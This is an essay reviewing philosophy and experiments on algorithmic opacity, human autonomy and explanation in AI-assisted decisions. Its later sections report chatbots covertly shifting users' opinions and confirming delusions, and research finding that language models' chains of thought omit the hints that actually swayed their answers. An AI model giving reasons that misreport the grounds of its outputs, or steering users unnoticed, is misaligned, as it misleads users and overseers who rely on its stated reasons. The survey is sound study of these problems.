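John Zerilli and colleagues (2019) use the same psychology to defend opaque algorithms. *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* (Peters 2022) sets out their argument and replies to it. The argument is that people can't fully explain what caused their decisions and are often mistaken about their own motives, which they hide, even from themselves, behind explanations invented afterwards. Since we still accept people's reasons as sufficient explanations, it would be unfair to demand a complete and accurate causal account from an algorithm, and a simplified explanation of the kind people give should be enough. In later work, Zerilli proposes that such explanations should let us predict the algorithm's behaviour at least as well as people's explanations let us predict theirs.

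Peters points out that Zerilli and colleagues move from saying that people are frequently mistaken about the grounds of their choices to denying that human decisions are ever more transparent than algorithmic ones. The second claim goes much further, and it looks less plausible given that Morris and colleagues found that people could often report how much weight they had given to different factors. Even if people and algorithms were equally opaque, we could remove the double standard by asking more of people, for instance by requiring a second doctor to examine the patient whenever the first acts on a hunch.

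### Peters's reply

Peters accepts that people's explanations of their decisions can be false, but thinks that giving an explanation changes what they do next. Suppose a recruiter says she rejected an applicant for lack of work experience, when in fact she disliked his manner. If she hires someone equally inexperienced the next day, her colleagues will call her inconsistent. By giving the reason, she has committed herself to acting on it, and if she keeps that commitment, experience will begin to affect her decisions. Her explanation is still false about the first applicant, but it becomes a better guide to how she will treat the next one. Philosophers call this mindshaping, because describing one's mind in a certain way helps to make the description true.

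Choice-blindness research provides some support. People who had defended a face they had not chosen tended to choose it when they saw the same pair again. Strandberg and colleagues (2018) gave people false feedback about their answers to a political question, and many accepted the opposite view as their own. The change was still detectable a week later, especially among those who had given reasons for the view.

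Software that explains a black box usually lacks this effect. One well-known method, LIME, makes small changes to an input, observes how the black box's output changes, and builds a simpler model that roughly matches it for similar cases. The simpler model has no influence on the black box. In Peters's example, an opaque system predicts that a prisoner will reoffend, and the explanation program gives the prisoner's age as the reason. The system actually relied on ethnicity, which is correlated with age in the records. The explanation will stay wrong until a programmer notices, whereas a judge who had wrongly cited age could start basing decisions on age. Developers could force the black box to follow its explanations, but then there would be little point in having it, because the simple rules in the explanations would be enough.

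Peters adds that human intuition can be opaque and still rest on good reasons. A doctor learns explicit rules in training, practises them until they become automatic, and may eventually forget why she follows them. Her quick judgements can still reflect reasons that she and her teachers once examined, though Peters acknowledges that they can also reflect prejudices she has picked up. A learned model finds its own correlations, and often no one has considered whether they are good reasons. Peters therefore worries about software that gives reasons in a human style, because users may assume that the software is bound to act on those reasons.

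Peters claims only that human decisions are sometimes more transparent for this reason. People can fail to live up to what they say, and Peters knows of no study comparing how well human and software explanations predict later decisions. The direct evidence is also mostly about preferences. Someone who defends her choice of a face and later chooses it again has become consistent in what she likes, but may not be choosing it for the reason she gave. As evidence that people also act consistently on their stated reasons, Peters relies mainly on the observation that they don't constantly accuse one another of inconsistency. That could also be because nobody checks. A recruiter who cites inexperience when rejecting women but overlooks it in men may go unchallenged for years if no one compares the files. Even if mindshaping makes a recruiter's later decisions fit a false explanation, the first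 applicant who received it was still misinformed about why he was rejected.

### Reasons added after the model's advice

Suppose the doctor treats the patient because the model advised it, then tells the family that she did so because the patient's lactate was high. The high lactate justifies the treatment, but it wasn't why she chose it. She resembles a participant defending the choice of a face she didn't choose, except that she could remember following the model's advice.

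If Peters is right, her explanation may still make a difference, because treatment continues after she decides to start it. Having cited lactate, she might measure it again that evening and stop the drug if it has returned to normal. Her decision about whether to continue would rest on a ground she knows and can judge, even though her original decision would still have rested on the model's record.

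Suppose her next patient's lactate is just as high, but the model advises against treatment. If she stands by what she told the previous family, she has a reason to question the advice. If she simply follows it and tells this family that their father was too frail, she isn't deciding by the reasons she states. She is then like the explanation program in Peters's example, which gives plausible reasons for outputs that those reasons can't affect. Mindshaping helps make her decisions her own only if the reasons she gives could sometimes lead her to depart from the model.

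In the earlier example, a doctor who followed her own reasons whenever she disagreed with the model would own more of her decisions in Peters's sense, but ten more patients in every hundred would get the wrong treatment than if she always followed the model.

She could avoid much of this conflict by giving the family her actual reasons, which were the model's track record and her own examination of their father. Giving these reasons also commits her to examining the next patient properly, finding out whether the track record covers people like him, and no longer relying on the model if its accuracy falls. She can do all of this without knowing why the model returned "treat", and her colleagues can notice if she fails to.

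## Experiments and usage records on people who take algorithmic advice

A doctor must know how much she relied on a model before she can honestly tell a family. In several experiments, people changed their minds because of suggestions from software and then denied that the software had influenced them. Most participants were students or online volunteers working on puzzles, essays or moral dilemmas, so these experiments are only indirect evidence about doctors and officials.

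### Influence that people do not notice

Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2026) built a word processor that suggested how to continue a sentence. Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, describes their two experiments. In the first, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing in schools. Some wrote unaided, while others saw suggestions of about 24 words in favour of testing, which they could accept by pressing tab. Afterwards, those who had seen suggestions were nearly half a point more favourable to testing on a five-point scale. This was true even of the 30% or so who accepted none of the suggested text. Reading the same arguments as a list before writing had a weaker effect on another group.

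In the second experiment, 1,097 people gave their opinions weeks before writing about the death penalty, voting rights for convicted felons, genetically modified food or fracking, so the researchers could measure how far those opinions moved. People who saw biased suggestions shifted towards the suggested views, while those who wrote unaided didn't shift. Most of the people who saw the suggestions called them reasonable and balanced, and denied that the assistant had affected their thinking. The researchers warned some participants about the bias beforehand and told others straight afterwards, but "nothing helped", Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, said in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*. They measured only short-term effects, so the new opinions may have faded within weeks.

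In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), 1,506 people wrote about whether social media is good for society, some with a language-model assistant that favoured one side. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) reports that those with the assistant were twice as likely as unaided writers to produce a paragraph agreeing with it, and that their own opinions shifted too.

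Suppose a participant later votes according to her new view of fracking and feels no conflict. She meets Frankfurt's test, since he doesn't ask where her motives came from. It is less clear whether she meets Christman's. The people who learned about the bias afterwards kept their new opinions, which might mean they accepted those opinions knowing how they had acquired them. But people can believe an assistant is biased and still think it didn't affect them. A debriefing also falls far short of the sustained reflection Christman requires.

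An earlier experiment, reported in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2023), asked people directly what they would have thought without advice. In December 2022, the researchers asked ChatGPT several times whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. Some of its answers argued for the sacrifice and some against. Each participant read one of these answers and then judged a case of this kind. In one version, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a large stranger off a bridge into its path. Whether most participants approved of pushing him depended on which answer they had read. Knowing that the advice came from a chatbot made almost no difference to their judgments.

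When asked, 80% of participants said they would have made the same judgment without the advice, but only 67% thought the others would have. Many of the 80% may have been right. But in most of the comparisons, the judgments people said they would have made without the advice differed depending on which answer they had read, by nearly as much as their real judgments did. If people had been able to discount the advice accurately, these hypothetical judgments would have been much the same whichever answer they had read.

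Krügel and colleagues recruited 1,851 people but analysed only the 767 who could correctly say afterwards who had advised them and what the advice was. They had planned these exclusions in advance, but excluding so many people after they had read the advice could still have distorted the comparison. *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) reports two studies with 1,925 people, in which the chatbot influenced people about as much as an expert did. But advice hardly changed some decisions, particularly those that rested on negative emotions, and advice to take a small reward immediately had no effect.

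These participants received an argument, unlike a doctor whose model returns only the word "treat". Someone who finds an argument convincing can repeat it, defend it and give it up if a friend shows her what is wrong with it. She has reasons she can evaluate, even if she has forgotten where she got them and doesn't know why the chatbot produced them. Failing to notice an influence therefore doesn't by itself make a judgment less one's own. If it did, few people could own anything they learned at school. A bigger worry is that the same people would have defended the opposite conclusion if they had happened to read a different answer.

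Having people decide first can make an influence noticeable. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2024) reports an experiment in which participants judged whether 12 faces looked more happy or more sad overall, saw a biased AI system's answer, and could then change their own. They changed it on about 33% of the trials in which the system disagreed with them, and on 0.3% of those in which it agreed. A hospital could ask a doctor to record her view before showing her the model's advice, so that she would know when the advice had changed her mind. But working with the biased system also made participants' own judgments more biased, so after a few months the doctor's first view might not be independent of the model.

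### Biases that remain after the advice stops

The best-known evidence that people keep a system's bias comes from *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023). Participants diagnosed an invented disease from pictures of tissue made up of dark and light cells. For half the participants, a sample was positive if it had more dark cells than light ones, and for the rest the rule was the reverse. Some participants also saw a label, supposedly from an AI system, that was correct for 50 of the 60 samples and wrong for the ten in which 40% of the cells were dark.

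In an experiment with 199 people, those who saw the labels misdiagnosed 35% of these ten samples, compared with 6% for those who worked alone. After the labels were removed, people who had seen them still got 18% of such samples wrong, compared with 5% for the others. They also tended to follow the system's bias when diagnosing new samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which had no right answer.

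A further experiment with 197 people found that practising alone first did not protect them from the system's mistakes. Among those who practised first, the error rate on the samples that the system mislabelled rose from 7% to 37% once the labels appeared. People who started with the labels made errors on 37% of these samples while they could see the labels and on 33% after the labels were removed. About four in five participants noticed at some point that the system made mistakes.

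Opacity can't explain these errors. The participants didn't know what the labels were based on, but they knew the rule for diagnosing the disease and could see the cells. People working without the labels hardly ever got the answer wrong. Many of those with the labels apparently stopped looking carefully, and telling them the real basis for each label might not have made them look again.

How long the bias lasts is unclear, because the unaided trials came immediately after the others. Vicente and Matute acknowledge that participants may have needed time to start paying attention again. If the effect does last, it complicates any contrast between decisions made with an algorithm and decisions made without one. After a hospital withdraws the model that favours patients who keep their appointments, doctors who have picked up the pattern may go on favouring those patients while believing that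 they are now deciding for themselves. Picking up the pattern would be harder for them than in the experiment, where the bias was tied to something participants could see. On a historical theory such as Mele's, whether the doctors' later decisions are their own would depend on how they picked it up.

Biased advice can also push people away from a prejudice. *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction with generative artificial intelligence* (2025) tested recommendations about which character traits suit men and women. The recommendations strengthened or reversed people's stereotyping depending on how they were slanted, whether or not a short description accompanied them. Someone who sincerely wants to treat men and women equally might welcome being influenced against stereotyping if she knew about it. The result would then be her own by Christman's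 test, although the influence bypassed her reasoning just as much as influence toward stereotyping would have.

### Accepting wrong answers

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, used questions with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. In the first of three experiments, 359 people answered seven such questions, and about two thirds of them could consult a chatbot. The researchers set it to give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, at random, with a short explanation.

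People without the chatbot answered 46% of the questions correctly. People who could use it answered 71% correctly when it was set to be correct and 32% when it was set to be wrong. They consulted it on about half the questions and followed about 80% of the wrong answers it gave them. Their confidence averaged 77%, compared with 65% for people working alone, even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

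Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning adopting an answer without working one out or checking it. They contrast it with using a calculator, where someone hands over one step but still directs the reasoning. The 80% figure overstates how much people surrendered, because the chatbot's wrong answers were the ones people tend to give anyway, and some participants would have made the same mistakes alone. The fall from 46% to 32% is a better measure of the harm.

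*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know", even when the advice is wrong and accuracy is incentivized* (2026) reports five experiments in which people could decline to answer. Access to advice that was usually wrong made them almost stop declining. When nothing was at stake, people with the advice attempted more questions than people without it but got fewer right, so some of them must have abandoned correct answers. They were also about two and a half times as confident. These results bear most directly on competence, which for Buijsman and colleagues includes noticing when to doubt.

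Money and feedback helped people reject wrong advice. In another of Shaw and Nave's experiments, with 450 people, some earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% for people who got neither rewards nor feedback. Rewards for accuracy also made people in the "I don't know" experiments rely on the advice less and override it more.

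This makes it harder to excuse people who accept bad advice. Someone who checks an answer when paid 20 cents could presumably have checked it without pay, so by Fischer's test she seems responsive to reasons and responsible for accepting an answer she didn't check. A defender might reply that the money replaced a habit of clicking with deliberation, which is a different mechanism, and that Fischer's test requires us to hold the mechanism fixed. The experiments can't settle this, but a hospital can give doctors time to check advice and tell them how their patients fared without settling it.

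When Shaw and Nave gave people only 30 seconds per question, accuracy fell whether or not the chatbot was right, but there was no reliable sign that people became worse at telling its good answers from its bad ones. Hurried people with a correct chatbot still did much better than hurried people working alone. A good model may therefore help a doctor most when she has forty alerts to clear and is least able to evaluate its advice.

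### Learning whom to trust

A doctor who relies on a model's track record may be going by a validation study or by her own experience with the model. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested how well people learn from such experience. Students answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and facts, and then discussed five of them with an adviser, which was in fact OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The instructions said the adviser might be wrong. In the first four conversations, it argued for the correct answer every time with some students and for the wrong answer every time with others. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the student.

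The table gives the share of students who ended up accepting the adviser's answer to the fifth and last question. The first two rows come from separate experiments with 123 and 128 students, who had been unsure about that question. The other rows come from an experiment with 420 students, about half of whom had conversations. In that experiment, the students had been confident and correct about the last question, so the adviser always argued for a wrong answer.

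| Last question | Feedback after each answer | Adviser right four times | Adviser wrong four times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student unsure | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Student unsure | No | 90% | 89% |
| Student confident and correct | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Student confident and correct | No | 38% | 48% |

Students who learned the right answers relied much less on an adviser that had misled them. When students weren't told the right answers, four wrong answers in a row from the adviser made no clear difference (the gap between 38% and 48% is small enough to be chance). Students trusted the adviser at first and lost that trust only when they saw evidence of its errors. Still, the adviser was more persuasive when it was right. In the first conversations, about questions on which students felt confident, it persuaded 84% of those who disagreed with it when it was right and 57% when it was wrong.

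Conversation also made the adviser more persuasive. In the largest experiment, it persuaded 42% of students when it could discuss the last question with them, and 17% when it only displayed an answer. The students were less critical of the adviser when they could question it, though a hospital might expect the opposite of doctors using a model that talks to them. Even after feedback showed that the adviser was unreliable, the students couldn't tell whether its errors were accidental or it had been instructed to mislead them.

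Jones and colleagues provide a warning about the doctor who trusts her model because of dozens of cases that she only half remembers. By Arpaly's standard, her trust rests on a good reason only if it responded to the model's successes and failures, which required her to find out how those patients fared. She may never see emergency patients again, and in cancer care she may wait years for an outcome. Even if a patient recovers, she can't see whether he would have recovered without the drug. Her confidence may then reflect how often she has used the model instead of how often it was right. If so, and a family asked how she knew the model was reliable, her experience would be a poor answer, although a validation study could still be a good one.

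### Loss of skill

Studies of skill follow people for longer, or compare groups with different working histories, but they are harder to interpret. Buijsman and colleagues collect several of them. Auditors who had mainly worked with decision-support software were less able to do audit tasks than others with similar experience. Financial professionals reported that as they relied more on AI, they knew less about their customers' data and how to do the work unaided. Doctors who had relied on such systems were less confident in their own diagnoses.

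A doctor who discovers that a model outperforms her may lose confidence without losing skill, because she now has a more accurate view of herself. Buijsman and colleagues distinguish cognitive deskilling, in which people lose the knowledge or ability to do a task, from metacognitive deskilling, in which they lose confidence in their unaided judgment. A doctor with the second problem might recognise that a drug the model recommends is wrong for her patient and still not dare to overrule it.

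The comparison of auditors has another weakness, since the firms that bought the software may also have trained people differently. An experiment by Darvishi and colleagues (2024) avoids this problem but covers a shorter period. Students who reviewed one another's work with prompts from an AI tool gave specific and relevant comments. When the researchers took the tool away, the students' comments became shorter and more generic. The students may never have learned to write good comments themselves, because they had relied on the tool.

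In medicine, the most direct evidence comes from endoscopy, in which doctors examine the inside of the body with a camera. Shaw and Nave cite Budzyń and colleagues (2025) as finding that repeatedly deferring to AI can make doctors worse at diagnosis when they work without it. Patients of these doctors get worse diagnoses whenever the software is unavailable. They may also get worse diagnoses when it is running, if the hospital relies on the doctor to notice what it misses.

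Whether lost skill makes a decision less one's own depends on what the person needs the skill for. Buijsman and colleagues point out that a programmer who can no longer write certain code by hand may be no less autonomous if she and her assistant together produce what she wants. An endoscopist might say the same if her only task were to remove growths that software had found. But if she has to decide whether the software is right, losing the skill takes away the competence she needs for that decision, even if her values and her sense of being in charge stay the same.

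### What users of a chatbot said afterwards

Experiments can show what causes a change, but they seldom involve choices that matter to the participants. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied choices that did matter to the people making them, using 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week of December 2025. Two of the four researchers were at Anthropic.

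On one definition, a person is situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments are not authentic to her values, or her actions don't fit her values. In one example, someone cares about a forest that a developer wants to clear. Short of time, she asks an AI system to write her comment for a public consultation, and the comment doesn't reflect her position. She knows the facts and her own values, but her action doesn't express those values. Deferring to a chatbot counts as disempowerment only if it has one of these results, so a theorist who holds that people can autonomously choose to defer could accept this definition.

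A person's values are rarely clear from a conversation, so Sharma and colleagues mainly measured potential for disempowerment, such as a user repeatedly asking the chatbot what to do about a relationship and accepting the answer. Severe potential was rare. Its most common form, in which the chatbot confirmed a delusion or supplied invented information, occurred in 0.076% of conversations. Moderate or severe potential of some kind occurred in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% of those about software.

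A smaller number of conversations showed signs that this potential had been realized. About 0.018%, or roughly 270 in the sample, contained evidence that someone had acted against their own values. Typically, a user had sent a partner or relative a message written by the chatbot and regretted it immediately. Summaries of these conversations, written by a language model, include the phrases "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition", which are illustrations, not exact quotations. About 0.048% of conversations contained evidence that someone had adopted a false belief, and most of those users showed no regret.

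Both figures are probably too low, since people who regret a message may not go back and tell the chatbot. They are also imprecise, because another Claude model classified the conversations on a four-point scale from none to severe. More than 95% of its ratings fell within one point of a human's, but "moderate" is within one point of both "mild" and "severe".

Regret is also an uncertain sign that an action was inauthentic, for the same reason as in Karlan's case of Dahlia. Many of these messages led to quarrels or rejection. If one had won back a former partner, its sender might have felt that the chatbot had given her the words she was looking for, and she could then have regarded the same message, produced in the same way, as entirely her own.

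Users' ratings show how much timing matters. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a larger share of approving ratings than average. So did conversations in which users had adopted false beliefs. Where there were signs that people had acted against their values, approval was well below average. Endorsement at the time can therefore give way to rejection within a single conversation, which is awkward for a theory that relies on what a person endorses when she acts. (Moderate and severe potential also became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the chatbot, its users or the kind of user who leaves ratings had changed.)

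The model's opacity played little part in these cases. Users could read the whole message before sending it, and the problems they later found were in the text. Waiting a day before sending it would have helped them more than learning why the model had written it.

### The feeling of having decided

The sense of agency is psychologists' term for the feeling of controlling one's actions and affecting the world through them. Kong (2026), in *Reconceptualizing the sense of agency*, divides it into three levels. Someone who turns on a light may feel that she decided to do it (decision-level agency), that she moved her hand (action-level agency) and that she made the room bright (outcome-level agency). Kong argues that researchers have concentrated on outcomes and, to a lesser extent, on movements. They have seldom measured whether people feel that a decision originated with them.

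Some researchers ask people how much control they felt. Others use an indirect measure called intentional binding. When people press a button and then hear a tone, they tend to judge the interval between the two as shorter than if they hadn't acted voluntarily. But this may be partly because they expect one event to cause the other. Results from the two measures often differ, so they may not be measuring the same thing.

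Kong's distinction explains how a doctor who clicks "accept" on forty alerts could feel in control. She moves the mouse, and each click makes the pharmacy send a drug. A researcher who measured her sense of agency over the movement or its result might get a high score, even if she had hardly any sense of having decided to treat anyone. The cursor experiment with swapped photographs suggests that people can mistake the feeling of controlling an action for the feeling of having made a decision. The two feelings are partly connected, since Kong mentions evidence that coercion weakens intentional binding even when people perform the action normally. A hospital that punished doctors for overruling its software might therefore reduce their sense of agency over the click itself.

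Even a good measure of decision-level agency wouldn't settle who owns a decision. Most people who read ChatGPT's moral advice felt that their judgments were independent of it, and many of them were wrong. The woman hypnotized into selling her house may also feel that selling was her own idea. So the feeling isn't sufficient for ownership on any theory in which it matters how a person came to decide. Frankfurt's theory comes closest to making it sufficient, because someone who feels no resistance to her motives will usually count as wholehearted.

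A decision can also be someone's own even if it doesn't feel that way. A doctor who follows the model despite her unease, because it is usually right when she disagrees with it, may go home feeling that the computer decided. The decision is still hers by Watson's test, and she can explain it to the family, as Westlund's theory requires.

The user who says "it wasn't me" about a message to her former partner may likewise be right that it didn't express her values. But she read it and chose to send it, and he can still fairly ask her why.

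## Whether explanations give people the real grounds

A doctor who asks why a model recommended treatment wants to judge whether the recommendation had good grounds. A man whose bank refused him a loan may care more about what he would have to change to get one. An explanation can help one of them without helping the other, and a false explanation can convince both.

### Knowing what to change

Vaassen (2022), in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, calls a system opaque to a person to the extent that she isn't in a position to grasp the causal explanations of its outputs. To find a cause, one changes one thing, holds everything else fixed, and sees whether the output (or its probability) changes. If a job applicant's chances rise when she replaces her references and changes nothing else, her references helped cause her earlier rejection. She can know this without knowing how the program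 stores information about references, just as she can know which knob controls the volume without understanding the electronics.

In Vaassen's main example, every application for a government job goes through a program called GOV-1, which picks better candidates than any committee or rival program could. Applicants trust it, and they can ask for a different system to reconsider their applications. But nobody knows how GOV-1 weighs the answers on its questionnaire. A student who wants a government job can't tell whether to spend a year abroad or work on her grades, or whether she was wrong to leave the student union for an extra maths course. She also can't weigh the job against other things she wants, such as a family or time to learn the sitar, because she doesn't know what she would have to do to get the job.

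Vaassen concludes that opacity can undermine autonomy even when a system is accurate, fair and open to appeal, because people shape their lives by planning, as Bratman also emphasises. A student who doesn't know how to qualify for a job has less control over whether she gets it, and so less responsibility for the result. The argument avoids the double standard that worries Zerilli and colleagues, because a human committee with secret criteria would obstruct her plans in the same way.

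The student doesn't need to know every cause of the decision. If she learned that her application activated one numbered node in a network and inhibited another, she couldn't do anything with that. Other patterns hold for too few applicants to matter. Vaassen imagines that a Twitter handle without numerals slightly improves the chances of white women with foreign law degrees and makes no difference to anyone else. The student needs patterns that hold across many applicants, such as that hardly anyone gets a job without a degree. Testers can look for these by varying the inputs and recording the outputs, without understanding the calculations in between.

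GOV-1 could therefore become transparent enough for the student while remaining a black box to its engineers. The official who hires people on its advice needs something different. If he learns that a year abroad raises a candidate's score more than top grades do, he can predict the program's recommendations, but he still has to judge whether a year abroad makes someone a better civil servant.

### Understanding what one cannot change

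Some people want an explanation even when it is too late to affect the outcome. Rubel, Castro and Pham, in *What We Informationally Owe Each Other*, account for this by distinguishing practical agency, the ability to act effectively on one's values, from cognitive agency, the ability to understand important parts of one's life and settle what to think about them. They base cognitive agency on Hieronymi's idea of evaluative control. A well-meant lie can violate someone's cognitive agency even if knowing the truth would not have changed what she did.

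The Red Cross turned down Catherine Taylor of Arkansas for a job because a company called ChoicePoint had confused her with another Catherine Taylor, in Illinois, who faced a drug charge. She then found at least ten other companies with false reports about her, one of which had added charges against a Chantel Taylor in Florida. Once she knew about the confusion, she could warn employers in advance or send them a more careful report of her own. But some of the companies refused to correct their records, so Rubel and colleagues argue that people in her position have a claim to correct false information as well as to see it. They think people have a stronger claim to information when a system makes errors and purports to judge something they are responsible for, such as a crime.

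In 2015 an accident left Carmen Arroyo's son Mikhail unable to speak, walk or care for himself, and she wanted him to live with her. The manager of her apartment complex ordered a check on him from a tenant-screening program called CrimSAFE. It reported a disqualifying criminal record but gave no date, description or outcome, and the manager refused to let him move in. Mikhail had no convictions. His mother couldn't contest a charge she knew nothing about, and by the time she learned the reason she could do little with it. Rubel and colleagues think she still had a claim, based on cognitive agency, to know that an automated check led to the refusal and that her son's condition played no part in it, though she didn't need the technical details.

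The manager made the decision but knew no more about the record than Carmen did. Even a doctor whose model returns only "treat" usually knows something about her patient, but the manager apparently accepted CrimSAFE's conclusion without asking whether a man who couldn't walk or speak was a danger to the neighbours.

Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023) argue in *What we owe to decision-subjects* that decision-makers owe duties of consideration to the people they decide about, and that using automated systems sometimes violates these duties. Some of the duties concern evidence, and a decision-maker can violate them by ignoring available evidence or by relying on evidence that it would be morally wrong to use. Others are practical and concern matters such as the rule used to make the decision.

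On this approach, the manager was at fault for failing to consider Mikhail, and sending his mother a full explanation afterwards wouldn't have corrected that. A manager who had met him and thought about his circumstances would have treated him better, even without knowing how CrimSAFE worked. So a decider with other evidence may be able to give someone proper consideration without evaluative access. This is harder if she has only the opaque output, because she can't tell whether it depends on something she ought not to use, such as a postcode that stands in for race.

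### When opacity might be justified

Lara (2025), in *Personal autonomy as an ethical foundation for opaque algorithmic decision systems*, accepts that opacity erodes autonomy in principle but argues that opacity is sometimes justified. The paper is about systems that distribute goods and services, for which black boxes are often the most efficient. Critics say that refusing to explain important decisions to people attacks their dignity. Lara thinks the criteria behind this objection can be interpreted in other ways that make the demand for transparency more flexible.

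Suppose a city has 1,000 places in a home-care scheme. A simple points system gives 800 places to the people who need care most, and an opaque model would give those people 900. The extra hundred people may be able to leave the house only if they get a place, so their autonomy is at stake too. It would be odd to protect autonomy by considering only people's interest in explanations. But the city could also test the opaque model and tell applicants which changes in their circumstances would affect the result, which would meet much of Vaassen's concern with little loss of accuracy.

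Vaassen also gives reasons for sometimes keeping criteria secret. If GOV-1 favoured graduates of expensive private universities, publishing this would mainly help families who could afford the fees. If it favoured members of debating clubs, students would join to improve their chances, and membership would become a worse sign of the skills it used to indicate. These reasons count against telling applicants, but not against telling the official who decides, or a doctor whose patients can't manipulate their blood tests. Vaassen takes a further reason from the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, and this one applies to deciders too. If experts may use only the reasons that non-experts can understand, they have to give up some of their best ones. Similarly, people who insist on understanding an algorithm's reasons could end up with a less reliable algorithm.

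### What would have changed the outcome

A counterfactual explanation can help the person affected by a decision by describing a small change that would have led to a different one. Rubel and colleagues take the idea from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell and apply it to the Arroyos' case, where the explanation would be that the manager would have accepted Mikhail if the program had found no criminal charge. Such explanations are easy to understand and compute, and a company can give them without revealing its algorithm.

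Suppose a lender approves a loan if

2 × income − 3 × missed payments ≥ 4,

where income is in units of €10,000. A man who earns €40,000 and has missed two payments scores 8 − 6 = 2, so the lender refuses him. With one missed payment fewer he would have scored 5, and with €10,000 more in income he would have scored 4. Either change would have brought approval. Both explanations are true, and he can use them to plan.

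Which explanation is more useful to the applicant depends on his circumstances. He can't undo a missed payment, though he may be able to wait until it drops off his record. A 25% pay rise may be out of reach. Vaassen cites the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's criticism that programs that look for the "minimal" change can't determine what is minimal for a particular person. Somebody with children at a local school may find it easier to get a better-paid job than to move to another postcode. Vaassen therefore wants people to have several realistic options, but leaves open whether lenders and employers could provide them in practice.

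The explanation also applies only to him. If his sister earns €20,000 and has missed two payments, she scores −2. One fewer missed payment would raise her score to 1, and €10,000 more in income would raise it to 0, so neither of the changes that would have got him a loan would get her one.

A loan officer who has to decide whether to follow the formula learns even less. Suppose a second lender approves a loan if 2 × income − 4 × missed payments is at least 2. The same man scores 0 there, and one fewer missed payment or €10,000 more income would again get him approved. But one missed payment cancels out €15,000 of income for the first lender and €20,000 for the second. Someone who earns €15,000 and has never missed a payment gets a loan only from the second. The officer can't tell from the two counterfactual explanations which formula she is following.

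Even with the whole formula, she would still have to ask why a missed payment should cancel out €15,000 of income. To answer, she would need to know how often past borrowers with different records had repaid, and how much risk the bank ought to take. She could work out every score on paper because the formula is fully transparent, but she can't judge whether its grounds are good unless she also knows why the weights are right.

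### Dividing the credit among the inputs

Feature attribution gives each input a share of the credit for an output. Tech Policy Press' *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decisionmaking in Europe's GDPR* contrasts such methods with tracing a decision tree, where anyone can follow the steps from an applicant's income and credit history to the result. Developers can't trace large language models and other complex systems this way, so they use methods such as LIME, which Peters criticised, and Shapley values. They apply these methods after the fact, and the model's internal structure remains opaque.

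Shapley values adapt a method from game theory for dividing a joint gain among the people who produced it. One starts from a baseline case, replaces its inputs one at a time with those of the actual case, and notes how much each replacement changes the output. These changes can depend on the order of replacement, so one averages each input's change over all possible orders.

The order makes no difference with a formula as simple as the lender's, but the choice of baseline does. Compared with someone who earns €50,000 and has missed no payments, the man who scored 2 is eight points worse off, two because of his income and six because of his missed payments. Compared with someone who earns €30,000 and has missed one payment, he is one point worse off, because his income adds two points and his missed payments take away three. So his income counts against him in the first explanation and in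 his favour in the second. Both explanations are correct, but a program that shows him only one could easily mislead him.

Shapley values can also hide how inputs work together. Suppose a model returns "treat" only if a patient has both high lactate and low blood pressure, and this patient has both. The baseline is a patient with neither. If we put in the high lactate first, the output doesn't change until we add the low blood pressure, which then gets all the credit. In the opposite order the lactate gets it, so each receives half on average. Now suppose another model returns "treat" if a patient has either sign. Whichever sign we put in first gets all the credit, and again each receives half on average. A doctor would see identical explanations for the two models. But if her patient's blood pressure recovered overnight, only the model that requires both signs would stop recommending treatment.

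Such methods simplify, and Rudin worries that they may leave out the details that produced the decision, or mistake a correlation for a cause. Vaassen replies that every explanation leaves things out, including those people give of ordinary events, so we should ask how often a method gives the right explanation where it is used. That seems fair, though it means somebody has to check each method in each setting.

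### Reasons written in words

Language models can write out their reasons in sentences, which are far easier to judge than a list of percentages. Many models now produce step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. If the chain of thought were faithful, meaning that it reported the operative grounds, a doctor who read it would have much of the access that the strong thesis requires. Researchers have been testing whether it is faithful.

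In an early test, Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave language models sample questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models were then more likely to choose A for a new question, but the reasons they wrote rarely mentioned the pattern. Similarly, Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers chose the stockings on the right but gave quality as their reason.

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic ran a similar experiment on reasoning models, which are trained to produce a long chain of thought. They added a hint to a question, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer, and looked at cases where the hint changed the model's answer. The models rarely mentioned the hints that had influenced them, according to a summary in *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026).

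*Lie to Me* (2026) describes more mixed evidence. In one comparison, three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than models without reasoning training, though the only hints were the user's stated opinions. Cornish and Rogers gave one of the three, DeepSeek-R1, 445 logic puzzles, and its reasoning acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. These models are all old now, and the percentages may be quite different for current ones.

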